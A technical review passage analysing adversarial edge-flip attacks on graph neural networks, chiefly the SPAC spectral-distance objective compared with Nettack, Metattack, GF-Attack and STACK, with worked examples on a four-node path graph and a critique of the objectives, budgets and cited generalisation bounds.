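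Their own measure, HidenSeek, replaces the fixed property with LEO, the learned scorer in the table. LEO trains only on the attacked graph, learning to tell existing edges from random unlinked pairs. In each round it drops the least plausible existing edges from its training examples, since these may come from the attacker. HidenSeek is the AUROC of LEO's scores for separating original edges from attack edges. Calculating the AUROC requires the clean graph, but LEO's scores don't, so a defender can use them directly.

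HidenSeek gave a clear signal even when the attack had added only 2% of the edges, while the older tests mostly stayed near zero. It was also harder to evade, but in the main experiment the adaptive attacker only chose the order in which to add a fixed set of PGD edges. An attacker who searched from the start for new edges that evade the scorer would be a harder test.

### Budgets for each node

A global budget does not restrict where the flips occur. On Citeseer with a 5% budget, for example, Metattack favours labelled nodes, with about 0.9 flips per labelled node and 0.1 per unlabelled node.

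A local budget caps the changes at each node, usually in proportion to its degree. This prevents the attacker from replacing a node's whole neighbourhood, but it allows very few changes at low-degree nodes. Under a cap of half the degree, the attacker can't change any edges at a node with only one, and such nodes are the easiest targets in the tests by Ngo and colleagues. The victim model would look much more robust under a local budget, partly because the attacker couldn't change edges at the most vulnerable nodes.

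### Can an attack change the right answer?

Robustness experiments assume that the correct class stays the same when the edges change, an assumption Gosch and colleagues (2023) question. According to Jo and colleagues, Gosch's team used synthetic graphs drawn from a known random model, for which the best possible classifier is also known. Researchers can then check whether an attack changes that classifier's prediction. If it does, the changed edges justify a change in the GNN's prediction too.

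A serious concern is that Nettack's budget can allow enough edge flips to change which class a node's edges favour. Consider two equally large classes, with links five times as likely within a class as between classes. In a sparse graph, each neighbour then shifts the odds by a factor of five towards its own class. If a node has three neighbours, all from its own class, its edges favour that class by 125 to 1. Removing one of these neighbours or adding one from the other class reduces the lead by one edge. The budget of d + 2 flips, where d is the node's degree, allows five such changes. These leave the node's own class two edges behind, so the edges favour the wrong class by 25 to 1.

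Whatever its degree d, a node whose neighbours all share its class starts with a lead of d edges and ends two behind. Even the ideal classifier would misclassify such a node unless the node's features favoured the true class by more than 25 to 1. A budget smaller than d would keep the lead positive.

There are two good replies. The first is that the true class often doesn't depend on the edges. A genetics paper is still about genetics after someone adds false citations to it, and a fraudulent account is still fraudulent after its owner buys followers. The operator suffers the same loss whether or not an ideal classifier would also have failed. This reply supports the claim that the attack does harm, but not the claim that the model has a flaw that better training could fix.

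The other reply is that the attacks also work with much smaller budgets. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, a single flip by Nettack misclassified about a third of the targets under poisoning. One flip can't outweigh a node's true neighbours if it has several, so at least some of these errors are probably failures of the model. It's hard to say how many, because nobody knows the ideal classifier for a real citation graph. Jo and colleagues give the same reason why the analysis by Gosch and colleagues is hard to extend beyond synthetic graphs.

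The objection is therefore strongest against results that use a budget of d + 2, and weaker against Metattack at 5%. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, each node has 0.28 flipped edges on average, compared with an average degree of 5.7. However, a global budget doesn't stop the attack from overwhelming individual nodes with flips.

### The budget in SPAC

SPAC, by Lin and colleagues, keeps only the global limit on the number of flips, with no degree test or set of attacker nodes. Its objective of shifting the spectrum also conflicts with preserving the graph's statistics. But an attack can do harm without a large change in the spectrum. The attacks on the four-node path turn it into another path with the same eigenvalues, so the spectral distance is zero even though the surrogate misclassifies one or two nodes.

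## Spectral distance as an attack objective

Nettack and Metattack score edge flips by their effect on a classifier's predictions, while SPAC uses their effect on the graph convolution, the averaging over neighbours that a GCN layer performs before applying its trained weights. Lin and colleagues reason that distorting this averaging as much as possible will also distort whatever the network computes from it.

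### Graph convolution as a filter

Let U be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian L, and Λ the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. A spectral filter g turns a signal x, such as one column of the feature matrix, into

U g(Λ) Uᵀ x.

Multiplying by Uᵀ measures how much of each eigenvector the signal contains. The filter then scales each amount by a factor that depends only on that eigenvector's eigenvalue, and multiplying by U adds the scaled eigenvectors back together.

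On the four-node path, the signal (1, 1, −1, −1) is 1 on class A and −1 on class B. Its coefficients are 1.97 on the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5, −0.34 on the one with eigenvalue 2, and 0 on the other two. The squared coefficients show that 97% of the signal's energy is at eigenvalue 0.5.

The filter g(λ) = 1 − λ multiplies the signal by D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). It halves the component at λ = 0.5 and reverses the sign of the component at λ = 2, giving (0.71, 0.21, −0.21, −0.71). Every node still has the sign of its class, but the signal is now weak at the border between the classes.

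### From the filter to the spectral distance

Lin and colleagues define the spectral distance between the original graph and the changed one as the change in the filter's factors:

‖ g(Λ) − g(Λ′) ‖₂,

where Λ′ holds the eigenvalues of the changed graph. They reach a usable formula in four steps.

1. Leave out the eigenvectors. The full change in the convolution is U′g(Λ′)U′ᵀ − U g(Λ)Uᵀ. The definition keeps only the middle factors and pairs the eigenvalues by rank, the smallest with the smallest and so on up the list.
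2. Cut the filter to first order. A general filter is a polynomial in λ with trainable coefficients. The GCN uses only the first two terms of a Chebyshev expansion, a standard way to approximate a function by polynomials, which leaves a straight line: φ₀ + φ₁(2λ/λ_N − 1), where λ_N is the largest eigenvalue.
3. Fix the numbers in it. Setting λ_N to 2, φ₀ to 1 and φ₁ to −1 gives g(λ) = 2 − λ. The SPAC paper writes 1 − λ, but the constant cancels in the next step.
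4. Subtract. What remains is

‖Λ − Λ′‖₂ = √( Σ (λ_i − λ′_i)² ).

SPAC looks for the flips within its budget that make this number as large as possible.

The first-order filter describes one layer without self-loops, but the victim model usually has two layers with self-loops. An attacker could correct this mismatch by using the eigenvalues of the GCN's own propagation matrix, which includes self-loops, and squaring the filter to account for the second layer. Spectral distance also leaves out the eigenvectors, which is harder to correct because they determine which nodes each filter factor affects.

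### What the attacker no longer needs

The formula contains no labels, features or model weights, so a SPAC attacker doesn't train a surrogate. The objective doesn't depend on training, so there is also no bilevel problem to solve. The attacker can use the same edge flips for evasion and poisoning, and for any task on the graph. For example, SPAC would choose the same edges in Cora whether the papers were classified by topic or by decade.

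Attacking without a surrogate avoids the risk of choosing one that models the victim poorly. This may have been a problem for Nettack on the two Wikipedia graphs, where it did badly. Many attackers also can't get the information a surrogate requires. *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that scores credit risk from a network of loans. Only the bank's staff use the model, so a customer who wants a better score can't query it and has no labels to train on.

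The attacker still needs to know the whole graph, since each eigenvalue depends on all the edges, whereas a direct Nettack attack did serious damage when the attacker knew only a tenth of the graph.

### Equal distances, opposite effects

The clean path has the spectrum 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2. Cutting edge 2-3 splits it into two pairs, and the spectrum becomes 0, 0, 2, 2. Adding edge 1-4 instead closes the path into a cycle with the spectrum 0, 1, 1, 2. In both cases two eigenvalues move by 0.5, so the spectral distance is √0.5 ≈ 0.707.

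The table compares the spectral distance of each kind of flip with the surrogate's margins after the flip. Removing 3-4 and adding 2-4 are mirror images of the flips in the last two rows.

| Flip | Spectral distance | Distance with self-loops | Margins of nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.621, 0.371, 0.371, 0.621 |
| Remove 2-3 | 0.707 | 0.392 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |
| Add 1-4 | 0.707 | 0.442 | 0.111, 0.111, 0.111, 0.111 |
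| Remove 1-2 | 0.707 | 0.434 | 1.000, −0.090, 0.444, 0.590 |
| Add 1-3 | 0.384 | 0.248 | 0.244, 0.244, 0.090, 0.436 |

Removing edge 2-3, the only edge between the classes, raises every margin to its maximum. Adding edge 1-4 lowers every margin to 0.111. An attacker who can flip one edge and chooses it by spectral distance has no reason to prefer either flip.

The class signal from above shows why the effects are opposite. On the clean path, nearly all of it is at eigenvalue 0.5. After the cut, all of it is at 0, where the filter 1 − λ leaves it unchanged. After the addition, all of it is at 1, where the filter multiplies it by 0. With the surrogate's self-loops, that factor is 1/3 per layer instead of 0, or 1/9 over two layers, which is the 0.111 in the table. The two changes move the eigenvalue by the same amount in opposite directions, and squaring the difference discards the direction.

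Better approximations don't solve this. With self-loops, the spectral distance is slightly larger for the added edge (0.442) than for the cut (0.392). But when measured through the surrogate's actual two-layer filter, (1 − λ̃)², the distance is larger for the cut (0.473) than for the added edge (0.432), even though the cut helps the classifier.

Keeping the direction of the eigenvalue change wouldn't be enough either. With self-loops, removing edge 1-2 and removing edge 2-3 both move the second-smallest eigenvalue from 0.27 to 0. After 2-3 is removed, the new eigenvector at 0 separates nodes 1 and 2 from nodes 3 and 4, which are the two classes. After 1-2 is removed, it separates node 1 from the other nodes, and node 2 is left with only class B neighbours.

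The eigenvectors account for that difference. Removing edge 1-2 lowers node 2's margin from 0.371 to −0.090, and the surrogate misclassifies the node. If the removal changed only the eigenvalues, the margin would rise to 0.675.

Spectral distance therefore measures the size of a disturbance, not its effect on the classes. It can still be a useful guide on real graphs. A sparse graph has far more missing edges than existing ones, and with seven classes of equal size, six out of seven random pairs of nodes belong to different classes. A large disturbance made mostly of added edges therefore tends to reduce homophily. This would help explain why SPAC raises misclassification in Lin and colleagues' tests, but the effect depends on the graph's sparsity and mix of classes, not on the objective.

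### Different graphs with the same spectrum

Some large changes to a graph leave the spectral distance at 0. Attacks that turn the path into another path do this, because renumbering the nodes never changes the eigenvalues. Graphs with different structures can also share a spectrum. A star of four nodes, in which one node links to the other three, has the eigenvalues 0, 1, 1, 2, and so does the cycle of four nodes. An attacker can therefore turn the cycle into the star with three flips, and the spectral distance stays at 0.

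Any graph of N nodes in two groups, with every node linked to all of the other group and none of its own, has the eigenvalues 0 and 2 once each and 1 for all the rest. A star of 100 nodes, which has 99 edges, therefore has exactly the same spectrum as such a graph with two groups of 50, which has 2,500 edges.

Such coincidences need a lot of regularity, and the self-loops in a GCN remove this one by giving the star the spectrum 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.25 and the cycle 0, 0.67, 0.67, 1.33. An attacker who wants a large distance will rarely encounter them. They matter more to a defender, because an unchanged spectrum does not guarantee that the edges are unchanged.

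### The generalisation bounds

To support attacking eigenvalues, Lin and colleagues cite two theoretical results that link the Laplacian's eigenvalues to the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. In the first, the gap of a single-layer GCN grows with the largest eigenvalue. In the second, an estimate of generalisation error is inversely proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue. Changing the eigenvalues might therefore make the model generalise worse.

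The result on the largest eigenvalue comes from Verma and Zhang (2019), in *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. They ask how much a trained model can change when someone swaps one training node for another. For a single layer trained on m nodes with T steps of stochastic gradient descent, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap is at most

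(1/m) · O(λ_G^(2T)) + ( O(λ_G^(2T)) + M ) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ),

where M is a constant that depends on the loss.

In the SPAC paper, λ_G is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, but Verma and Zhang define it as the largest absolute eigenvalue of the filter g(L). *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) states the result the same way.

The eigenvalues of the GCN's filter are 1 − λ̃, where the values of λ̃ always include 0 and never reach 2. The filter's largest absolute eigenvalue is therefore exactly 1 on every graph, and no edge flip can change it, so Verma and Zhang's theorem gives little support for spectral distance as an attack objective against GCNs. Verma and Zhang instead conclude from the theorem that normalised filters are safe, because their eigenvalues stay bounded however large the graph grows. Their experiments found much larger gaps for filters without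 normalisation, but they compared types of filter, not clean and attacked graphs.

The bound as the SPAC paper states it doesn't help much. The largest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian can't exceed 2, and on the four-node path it already equals 2, so an attacker could only lower it. Raising an upper bound also allows a larger gap without guaranteeing one. The theorem covers one layer and smooth activation functions, while the standard victim model has two layers and uses ReLU, which isn't smooth. According to the survey, later work by Zhou and Wang covers several layers, but its bounds also involve the product of the filter and the node features, which SPAC ignores.

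For the result on the second-smallest eigenvalue, Lin and colleagues cite *Graph Laplacian Regularization for Large-Scale Semidefinite Programming* by Weinberger, Zhu and colleagues. That paper estimates sensor positions from the distances between neighbouring sensors, and uses the smoothest eigenvectors of the Laplacian to shrink the optimisation problem, so the citation looks like a mistake. Verma and Zhang mention an estimate of the right form, but credit it to work on learning with Laplacian regularisation, which penalises a model for giving neighbouring nodes different outputs. Such a model is different from a GCN.

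According to the estimate, the attacker should make the second-smallest eigenvalue smaller. On the path, cutting edge 2-3 lowers it to 0, the most any flip can, but gives every node a perfect margin. Most successful attacks add edges between classes, which usually raises this eigenvalue by connecting the clusters more tightly, so under the estimate these additions would usually count as improvements.

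Lin and colleagues also cite Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, who analyze how far a filter's output can move when edges change. They find that filters are less stable when the changed edges end at low-degree nodes or cluster around a single node. This analysis is more relevant because it deals with edge changes directly. Like the spectral distance, though, it concerns how far the output moves, not whether it crosses a class boundary.

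Lin and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they perturb the eigenvalues without controlling the eigenvectors, which also affect the filter, and they suggest addressing this in future work.

### An earlier objective for DeepWalk

*Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) introduced an attack that works through eigenvalues before SPAC did. Its target was DeepWalk, which learns node representations, or embeddings, from random walks on the graph. Random walks are hard to attack because flipping a single edge changes which walks can occur, and gradients can't pass through the sampling.

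They get around this with an earlier result that DeepWalk, under certain assumptions, amounts to factorising a matrix. The matrix records how often two nodes turn up close together on a walk. A singular value measures the strength of one component of a matrix, and the best embedding with K dimensions keeps the K largest singular values and throws away the rest. The loss left after training is therefore

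√( σ²_(K+1) + … + σ²_N ),

where the σ are the singular values in descending order. The attacker makes this discarded part as large as possible.

This formula also removes the bilevel problem, and with better justification than SPAC. It gives the loss of the best embedding for any graph the attacker proposes, so it already includes the result of training. SPAC leaves training out and relies on the disturbance persisting after training.

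Two simplifications connect the loss to the spectrum. Bojchevski and Günnemann drop a logarithm from the matrix, and they replace each singular value with an upper bound:

σ ≤ (1/d_min) · | μ + μ² + … + μ^w |.

Here d_min is the smallest degree in the graph, w is the length of the window that defines "close together", and μ is an eigenvalue of D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), which equals 1 − λ for an eigenvalue λ of the normalized Laplacian. The attack therefore uses the same eigenvalues as SPAC but weights them according to their role in DeepWalk.

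Their appendix has a version for spectral embedding, which uses the K eigenvectors with the smallest Laplacian eigenvalues as the nodes' vectors. The attacker tries to raise the loss, which is the sum of those K eigenvalues. Unlike SPAC, this objective distinguishes raising the eigenvalues from lowering them. On the four-node path with K = 2, the sum is 0.5 before the attack, 0 after cutting 2-3, 0.77 after adding 1-3 and 1 after adding 1-4. The attacker can't remove 1-2 because the attack never isolates a node. The attacker therefore adds 1-4, the flip that lowers every margin to 0.111, without seeing any labels.

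A spectral attack can therefore take the direction into account even without labels. The signed version does assume that the smoothest patterns in the graph line up with the classes. This assumption holds on the path and is plausible wherever homophily is strong, but it could easily point the attack the wrong way on a graph like Squirrel or Chameleon, where linked pages mostly differ in class.

Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments also show that a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean more classification errors. Among their simple baselines, removing edges between high-degree nodes raised DeepWalk's loss the most but did not damage node classification the most. When they transferred their own attack to a GCN on Cora-ML, removing 250 edges lowered its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by 3.3%, while removing 500 lowered it by only 2.3%. That could be noise, but if the size of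 the disturbance determined the damage, removing 500 edges should have lowered the score more.

For attacks on a single node, they drop the general loss, which they call suboptimal for that purpose. They train a classifier on the clean embedding, which requires labels, and estimate how each flip changes the target's vector, which requires the eigenvectors. They then choose the flips that lower the classifier's margin most.

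### GF-Attack and the discarded frequencies

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2020), in *A Restricted Black-Box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, extended the idea of a discarded part to GCNs and added node features. Their attack, GF-Attack, treats the victim as a filter applied to X and asks how much of the output would be lost if the filter kept only its strongest components. For a GCN with K layers, the attacker maximises an upper bound on this loss. Written with Laplacian eigenvalues, it is

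Σ (2 − λ′_i)^(2K) · Σ ‖u_iᵀ X‖²,

where both sums run over the components with the largest eigenvalues, 128 of them in the experiments, and u_i is the eigenvector that belongs to λ_i. The factor 2 − λ is the first-order filter from SPAC's derivation. It is 0 at the highest possible frequency, so the objective rises when high frequencies move down and the filter starts to let them through. In other words, the attacker tries to let in the sharp differences between neighbours that a GCN normally smooths away.

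GF-Attack needs the node features but no labels or predictions. It also needs the victim's type, because a GCN and a random-walk method such as DeepWalk have different filters. The objective does not include the target node, so the attack is targeted only because it restricts the candidates to edges at the target. It scores each candidate by the same global quantity and takes the highest.

The features may matter less than they appear to in the formula. For each candidate flip, the published algorithm re-estimates the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. If the eigenvectors keep their clean-graph values, the second sum is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking.

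On the path, with node 1 as the target and the two highest frequencies in the sum, the eigenvalue part is 1 after either adding edge 1-4 or removing edge 1-2. Adding 1-4 lowers node 1's margin to 0.111, while removing 1-2 raises it to 1. The approximate eigenvalues that GF-Attack uses happen to break the tie in favour of 1-4. So the objective has a direction, but a global quantity doesn't distinguish a flip that hurts the target from one that only isolates it.

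Chang and colleagues tested how closely the filter in the objective has to match the victim. They attacked GCNs and their linear counterparts with two to five layers, using filters of different orders. Every order worked on every model, and the order-5 filter was best in most cases, even against shallower networks. This helps an attacker who doesn't know the victim's depth. It also suggests that SPAC loses little by using a first-order filter, but it doesn't show whether leaving out the eigenvectors matters.

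### The strict black-box objective

Xu and colleagues published their attack, STACK, shortly before SPAC, and it is the closest to it. They rule out queries, labels and any knowledge of the type of victim, so they want an objective that fits many models at once. Their starting point is a family of filters,

S = D^(−α) A D^(−1+α),

with self-loops included in A. Setting α to 1/2 gives the GCN's matrix, and setting it to 1 gives the matrix of a random walk. The attacker would ideally maximise

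‖ S′ᵏ − Sᵏ ‖_F,

the square root of the sum of all squared changes in the entries of the filter, where k is the number of steps it takes.

This is a more complete measure than spectral distance, because the entries depend on the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. Its drawback is that the best flips depend on α, which the attacker doesn't know. The eigenvalues of S are the same for every α, so Xu and colleagues replace the objective with a lower bound that uses only them:

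| √(Σ μ′_i^(2k)) − √(Σ μ_i^(2k)) |,

where the μ are the eigenvalues of S. It compares the overall size of the two lists of eigenvalues and not the lists entry by entry, so two different spectra of the same size count as equal.

For the GCN's matrix and k = 1, SPAC's distance is the distance between the sorted lists of eigenvalues, which is at least the difference in size and at most the change in the matrix. For the cut at 2-3, with self-loops, the difference in size is 0.145, SPAC's distance is 0.392 and the change in the matrix is 0.558. The attack that turns the path into 1-3-2-4 misclassifies two of the four nodes, yet the difference in size and SPAC's distance are both 0, while the change in the matrix is 1.155.

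| Attack | What the attacker increases | Needed besides the graph | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | The part of DeepWalk's matrix that the embedding discards | DeepWalk's settings | Increases only |
| GF-Attack | The weight of the filter's weakest components | Features, type of victim | Increases only |
| STACK | The change in the overall size of the filter's eigenvalues | Nothing | Either |
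| SPAC | The distance between the sorted eigenvalues | Nothing | Either |

Xu and colleagues checked how much is lost by using only the eigenvalues. On Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, they compared the change in the full filter with their approximation of the lower bound. The values had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.91, and their rankings 0.91 to 0.93. This is the best evidence that leaving out the eigenvectors is tolerable in practice. Flips that barely move the eigenvalues but rearrange the eigenvectors, as on the path, seem to be uncommon among the changes they measured.

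Xu and colleagues also used PGD to maximise the change in the full filter. With a budget of 10% of the edges on Cora-ML, this attack lowered a GCN's F1 score by 4.2%, against 5.3% for the version that uses only eigenvalues. Including the eigenvectors gave no advantage here, but the two attacks also search in different ways, and the researchers attribute the weaker result to PGD's use of fractional edges. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from controlling the eigenvectors.

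Even a high correlation with the change in the filter does not show whether a flip helps or harms classification. Cutting edge 2-3 makes the classification perfect and adding edge 1-4 nearly destroys it, yet the two flips change the full filter matrix by almost the same amount, 0.558 and 0.548.

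## How edge changes are found for a spectral objective

SPAC's objective is hard to maximise. A flip either happens or doesn't, so a set of flips can't be improved through small adjustments. The eigenvalues also depend on the whole graph, so each candidate flip needs its own computation. At one second per computation, scoring each of Cora's 3.67 million pairs of nodes once would take six weeks and determine only one flip. Lin and colleagues instead make gradual, partial changes to all pairs and choose the actual flips at the end.

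### Relaxing the flips

The scheme is the PGD attack from *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind STACK. They write the changed graph as

A′ = A + C ∘ S,

where S has a 1 for every pair to flip and a 0 elsewhere, C is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The relaxation lets each entry of S take any value between 0 and 1, so an edge can be 30% present. Applied to the spectral distance, the search runs as follows:

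1. Give every pair a starting value between 0 and 1.
2. Build the weighted graph A′ and compute its spectral distance from the original graph.
3. Compute the gradient of the distance for every pair and move each value along it.
4. Project the values back into the permitted range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 100 rounds are complete.
6. Treat each final value as a probability and draw the actual flips.

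The projection in step 4 must keep each value between 0 and 1 and their sum within the budget. Xu and colleagues prove that the nearest permitted point takes one of two forms. If clipping the values to the range 0 to 1 already meets the budget, the clipped values are the projection. Otherwise the attacker subtracts the same constant from every value before clipping, and finds that constant by bisection.

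Suppose the budget on the four-node path is one flip, and a gradient step has left 0.9 on pair 1-4, 0.5 on each of 1-3 and 2-4, and 0 on the rest. The sum is 1.9, which is over the budget, so the attacker subtracts 0.3 from each of the three values and gets 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A random draw from these probabilities flips only 1-4 38% of the time, flips nothing 26% of the time, and breaks the budget by flipping more than one pair 23% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore draw 20 times, discard the draws over budget and keep the one that does the most damage.

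SPAC's published algorithm is less specific about the budget. The problem statement includes it, but the projection step only restricts values to between 0 and 1, and the last line samples the flips once. An attacker who followed the algorithm exactly could exceed the budget, so a working version needs a projection that also enforces this limit, and repeated sampling.

### Relaxation against greedy search

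Metattack commits to one flip per round, as Nettack does, so a budget of 5% of Cora's 5,278 edges takes about 264 rounds, each with its own training run. The relaxed search takes 100 steps whatever the budget, and it can undo a change that looked good early on. However, the attacker optimises a graph with fractional edges, then uses a different graph sampled at random from it.

Xu and colleagues tested this trade-off on a classification loss. Their greedy baseline is Meta-Self without retraining, so both it and PGD attack the same fixed GCN. The table gives that model's misclassification rate (%) after each attack changed 5% of the edges.

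| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, margin loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

The relaxed search beats the greedy one by 1.4 to 2.8 points. The losses are similar enough that the difference probably comes mostly from the search.

For poisoning, Xu and colleagues alternate between training the weights on the current fractional graph and taking a gradient step on the flips. They call this the min-max attack, and Lin and colleagues call it Max-Min. It treats the weights as constant during each flip step, so it doesn't need to differentiate through training as Metattack does. On retrained models, its error rate was 30.8% on Cora, against 29.6% for Meta-Self. On Citeseer, its better version only matched Meta-Self, with 39.6% against 39.7%. Xu and colleagues warn that the retrained weights come from the alternating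 procedure and may be poorly trained, which would inflate the error rates.

Some methods fall between greedy search and relaxation. Liu and colleagues describe EpoAtk as greedy, except that it occasionally passes over the edge with the largest gradient and chooses among several candidates by their actual loss. SPAC uses both kinds of search. It uses the relaxation when it runs alone or is combined with a PGD attack. When Lin and colleagues add the spectral distance to Metattack's loss, they keep Metattack's greedy rule of flipping the node pair with the largest gradient in each round.

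### The derivative of an eigenvalue

Step 3 requires the derivative of each eigenvalue with respect to each edge. Let û be an eigenvector of L with length 1, so that L û = λ û. After a small change dL, the eigenvalue and the eigenvector both change a little, and to first order

dL û + L dû = dλ û + λ dû.

Multiply both sides from the left by ûᵀ. Because L is symmetric, ûᵀL equals λûᵀ, so the two terms with dû cancel. Since ûᵀû = 1, what remains is

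dλ = ûᵀ dL û.

The derivative of λ with respect to the entry of L in row p and column q is therefore û_p û_q. These derivatives form the matrix û ûᵀ, the outer product of the eigenvector with itself, so the attacker can compute them without knowing how the eigenvector changes.

Raising the weight of an edge i-j changes L at that entry, and it also raises two degrees, which changes L at every other edge of i and j. Adding up these effects gives

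∂λ/∂a_ij = (u_i − u_j)² − λ (u_i² + u_j²), where u_i = û_i/√d_i.

Adding an edge raises the eigenvalue if the eigenvector's values at the two endpoints differ sharply. The second term corrects for the increase in the endpoints' degrees. The sign reverses for an existing edge because a flip lowers its weight.

The gradient of the spectral distance is a weighted sum of these derivatives over all eigenvalues. Eigenvalue k has the weight (λ′_k − λ_k)/‖Λ′ − Λ‖, so the eigenvalues that have already moved furthest count the most, and the search tends to continue in its initial direction. On the unchanged graph, the weights are 0/0 and the objective is at its minimum, so the attacker has to start slightly away from that graph, and the starting values influence where the search goes.

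On the four-node path, suppose all six pairs start with the same tiny value. The gradient is then 1.10 for adding 1-4, 0.74 for adding 1-3 or 2-4, 0.14 for removing 1-2 or 3-4, and −0.27 for removing 2-3. When the edges are flipped completely, adding 1-4 and removing 2-3 both give a distance of 0.707. The relaxed search happens to add 1-4, the flip that harms the classifier.

### Repeated eigenvalues

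The derivation assumes that λ has a single eigenvector, up to sign. If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span gives another valid pair, so û ûᵀ is not uniquely defined.

Adding edge 1-4 to the path creates this problem, because the resulting cycle has the eigenvalue 1 twice. In one valid pair of eigenvectors, one vector is nonzero only on nodes 1 and 3, and the other only on nodes 2 and 4. With this pair, raising the weight of edge 1-3 moves one eigenvalue at a rate of 0.5 and doesn't change the other. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives a rate of 0.25 for each. The rates always add up to 0.5, but the two eigenvalues enter the gradient of the spectral distance with opposite weights, because they were 0.5 and 1.5 in the original path. The gradient for edge 1-3 can therefore be anything from −0.354 to +0.354, depending on which eigenvectors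 the software returns.

The correct value is −0.354. Adding edge 1-3 to the cycle raises the larger of the two eigenvalues from 1 to 1.33, closer to its original 1.5, and the distance falls from 0.707 to 0.624.

Lin and colleagues attribute repeated eigenvalues to symmetry in the graph. They add a tiny random number to every entry of A′, using the same number for i-j and j-i to keep the matrix symmetric. The noise almost surely separates the eigenvalues, so every derivative exists. However, the noise also determines which eigenvectors appear, so on the cycle the sign of the gradient for edge 1-3 would be partly random. A step in a poor direction matters less in a search with 100 steps than in a greedy one, because later steps can correct it.

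Symmetry does not guarantee repeated eigenvalues. The path looks the same from both ends but has four distinct eigenvalues. In real graphs, repeated eigenvalues come from ordinary structures. Each disconnected piece contributes its own eigenvalue of 0, and three papers whose only link is to the same paper produce the eigenvalue 1 at least twice.

This problem would be worse for an attack that also controlled the eigenvectors. The derivative of an eigenvector involves dividing by the gaps between its eigenvalue and the others, so it becomes very large when another eigenvalue is nearly equal to its own. The derivative of an eigenvalue stays moderate, and a tiny amount of noise is enough to make it usable.

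A search without gradients would avoid the issue. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that relaxing the flips leads to solutions far from the best ones, and searches over whole flips with an evolutionary algorithm. Such a search also works for objectives that have no derivative. With a spectral objective, though, each candidate set of flips would still require an eigenvalue computation.

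### What each step costs

In every step, SPAC computes all eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph, which takes time proportional to n³ for a graph with n nodes. T steps take O(Tn³ + Tn²) time. The gradient has an entry for every pair of nodes, so memory use grows as n², as in Metattack.

Lin and colleagues' cheaper version, SPAC-approx, makes two changes:

- It uses only the 128 lowest and 64 highest eigenvalues. The Lanczos algorithm, a standard method for finding the eigenvalues at the ends of a spectrum, gets these in time proportional to 192 n².
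- It computes them exactly only in every tenth step. In between, it estimates their shifts from the last known eigenvectors.

Together, these approximations reduce the running time to O((1 + 192/10) · T n²). On Cora, the 192 eigenvalues are about 7% of the spectrum. Dropping the middle of the spectrum is reasonable for a two-layer GCN because the filter (1 − λ)² is flat around λ = 1, so shifts in those eigenvalues hardly change it. Lin and colleagues varied the number of eigenvalues and the interval between exact computations, and the attack did not weaken dramatically.

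The table gives their average running times in seconds for an evasion attack with 100 steps and a budget of 5% of the edges.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAC | 212.5 | 116.1 | 44.2 | 352.5 |
| SPAC-approx | 75.5 | 60.9 | 23.0 | 147.3 |
| GF-Attack | 66.7 | 57.2 | 21.7 | 132.2 |
| DICE | 55.6 | 46.7 | 14.8 | 127.7 |

The approximation makes SPAC 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast, far less than expected from the formulas. On Cora, n³ is about 134 times as large as 20.2 n². The exact method's running times don't follow n³ either. Citeseer has more nodes than Cora in these tests (3,312 against 2,708) but took about half as long. BlogCatalog, a social network with 5,196 nodes, would take seven times as long as Cora if time grew with n³, but it took 1.7 times as long.

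Much of the measured time may be overhead unrelated to the spectrum, since DICE took 55.6 seconds on Cora without computing gradients or eigenvalues. At these sizes the approximation saves a few minutes at most. It would matter more on graphs with tens of thousands of nodes, where the n³ term dominates the running time, but Lin and colleagues didn't test any graph that large.

### Estimating a shift from one flip

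The estimate between exact computations uses perturbation theory, which predicts how eigenvalues change when a matrix changes slightly. Lin and colleagues adapt the estimate from Bojchevski and Günnemann, who needed a score for single edge flips that was quick to compute in their attack on DeepWalk.

Bojchevski and Günnemann start from the equation

A u = μ D u,

which has the same eigenvalues μ = 1 − λ as the normalised matrix D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). Flipping an edge alters the normalised matrix at every edge of both end nodes. In the equation above, the flip only adds or subtracts 1 at two entries of A and two entries of D. Scaling u so that uᵀDu = 1 and repeating the earlier derivation gives

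Δμ ≈ uᵀ(ΔA − μ ΔD)u = w (2 u_i u_j − μ (u_i² + u_j²)),

where w is +1 if the flip adds edge i-j and −1 if it removes it. With the eigenvectors in hand, each estimate takes constant time.

The formula is the earlier derivative written for μ instead of λ. Bojchevski and Günnemann use it to extrapolate the effect of a whole edge flip, whereas exact SPAC takes small steps and recomputes the eigenvectors at each step.

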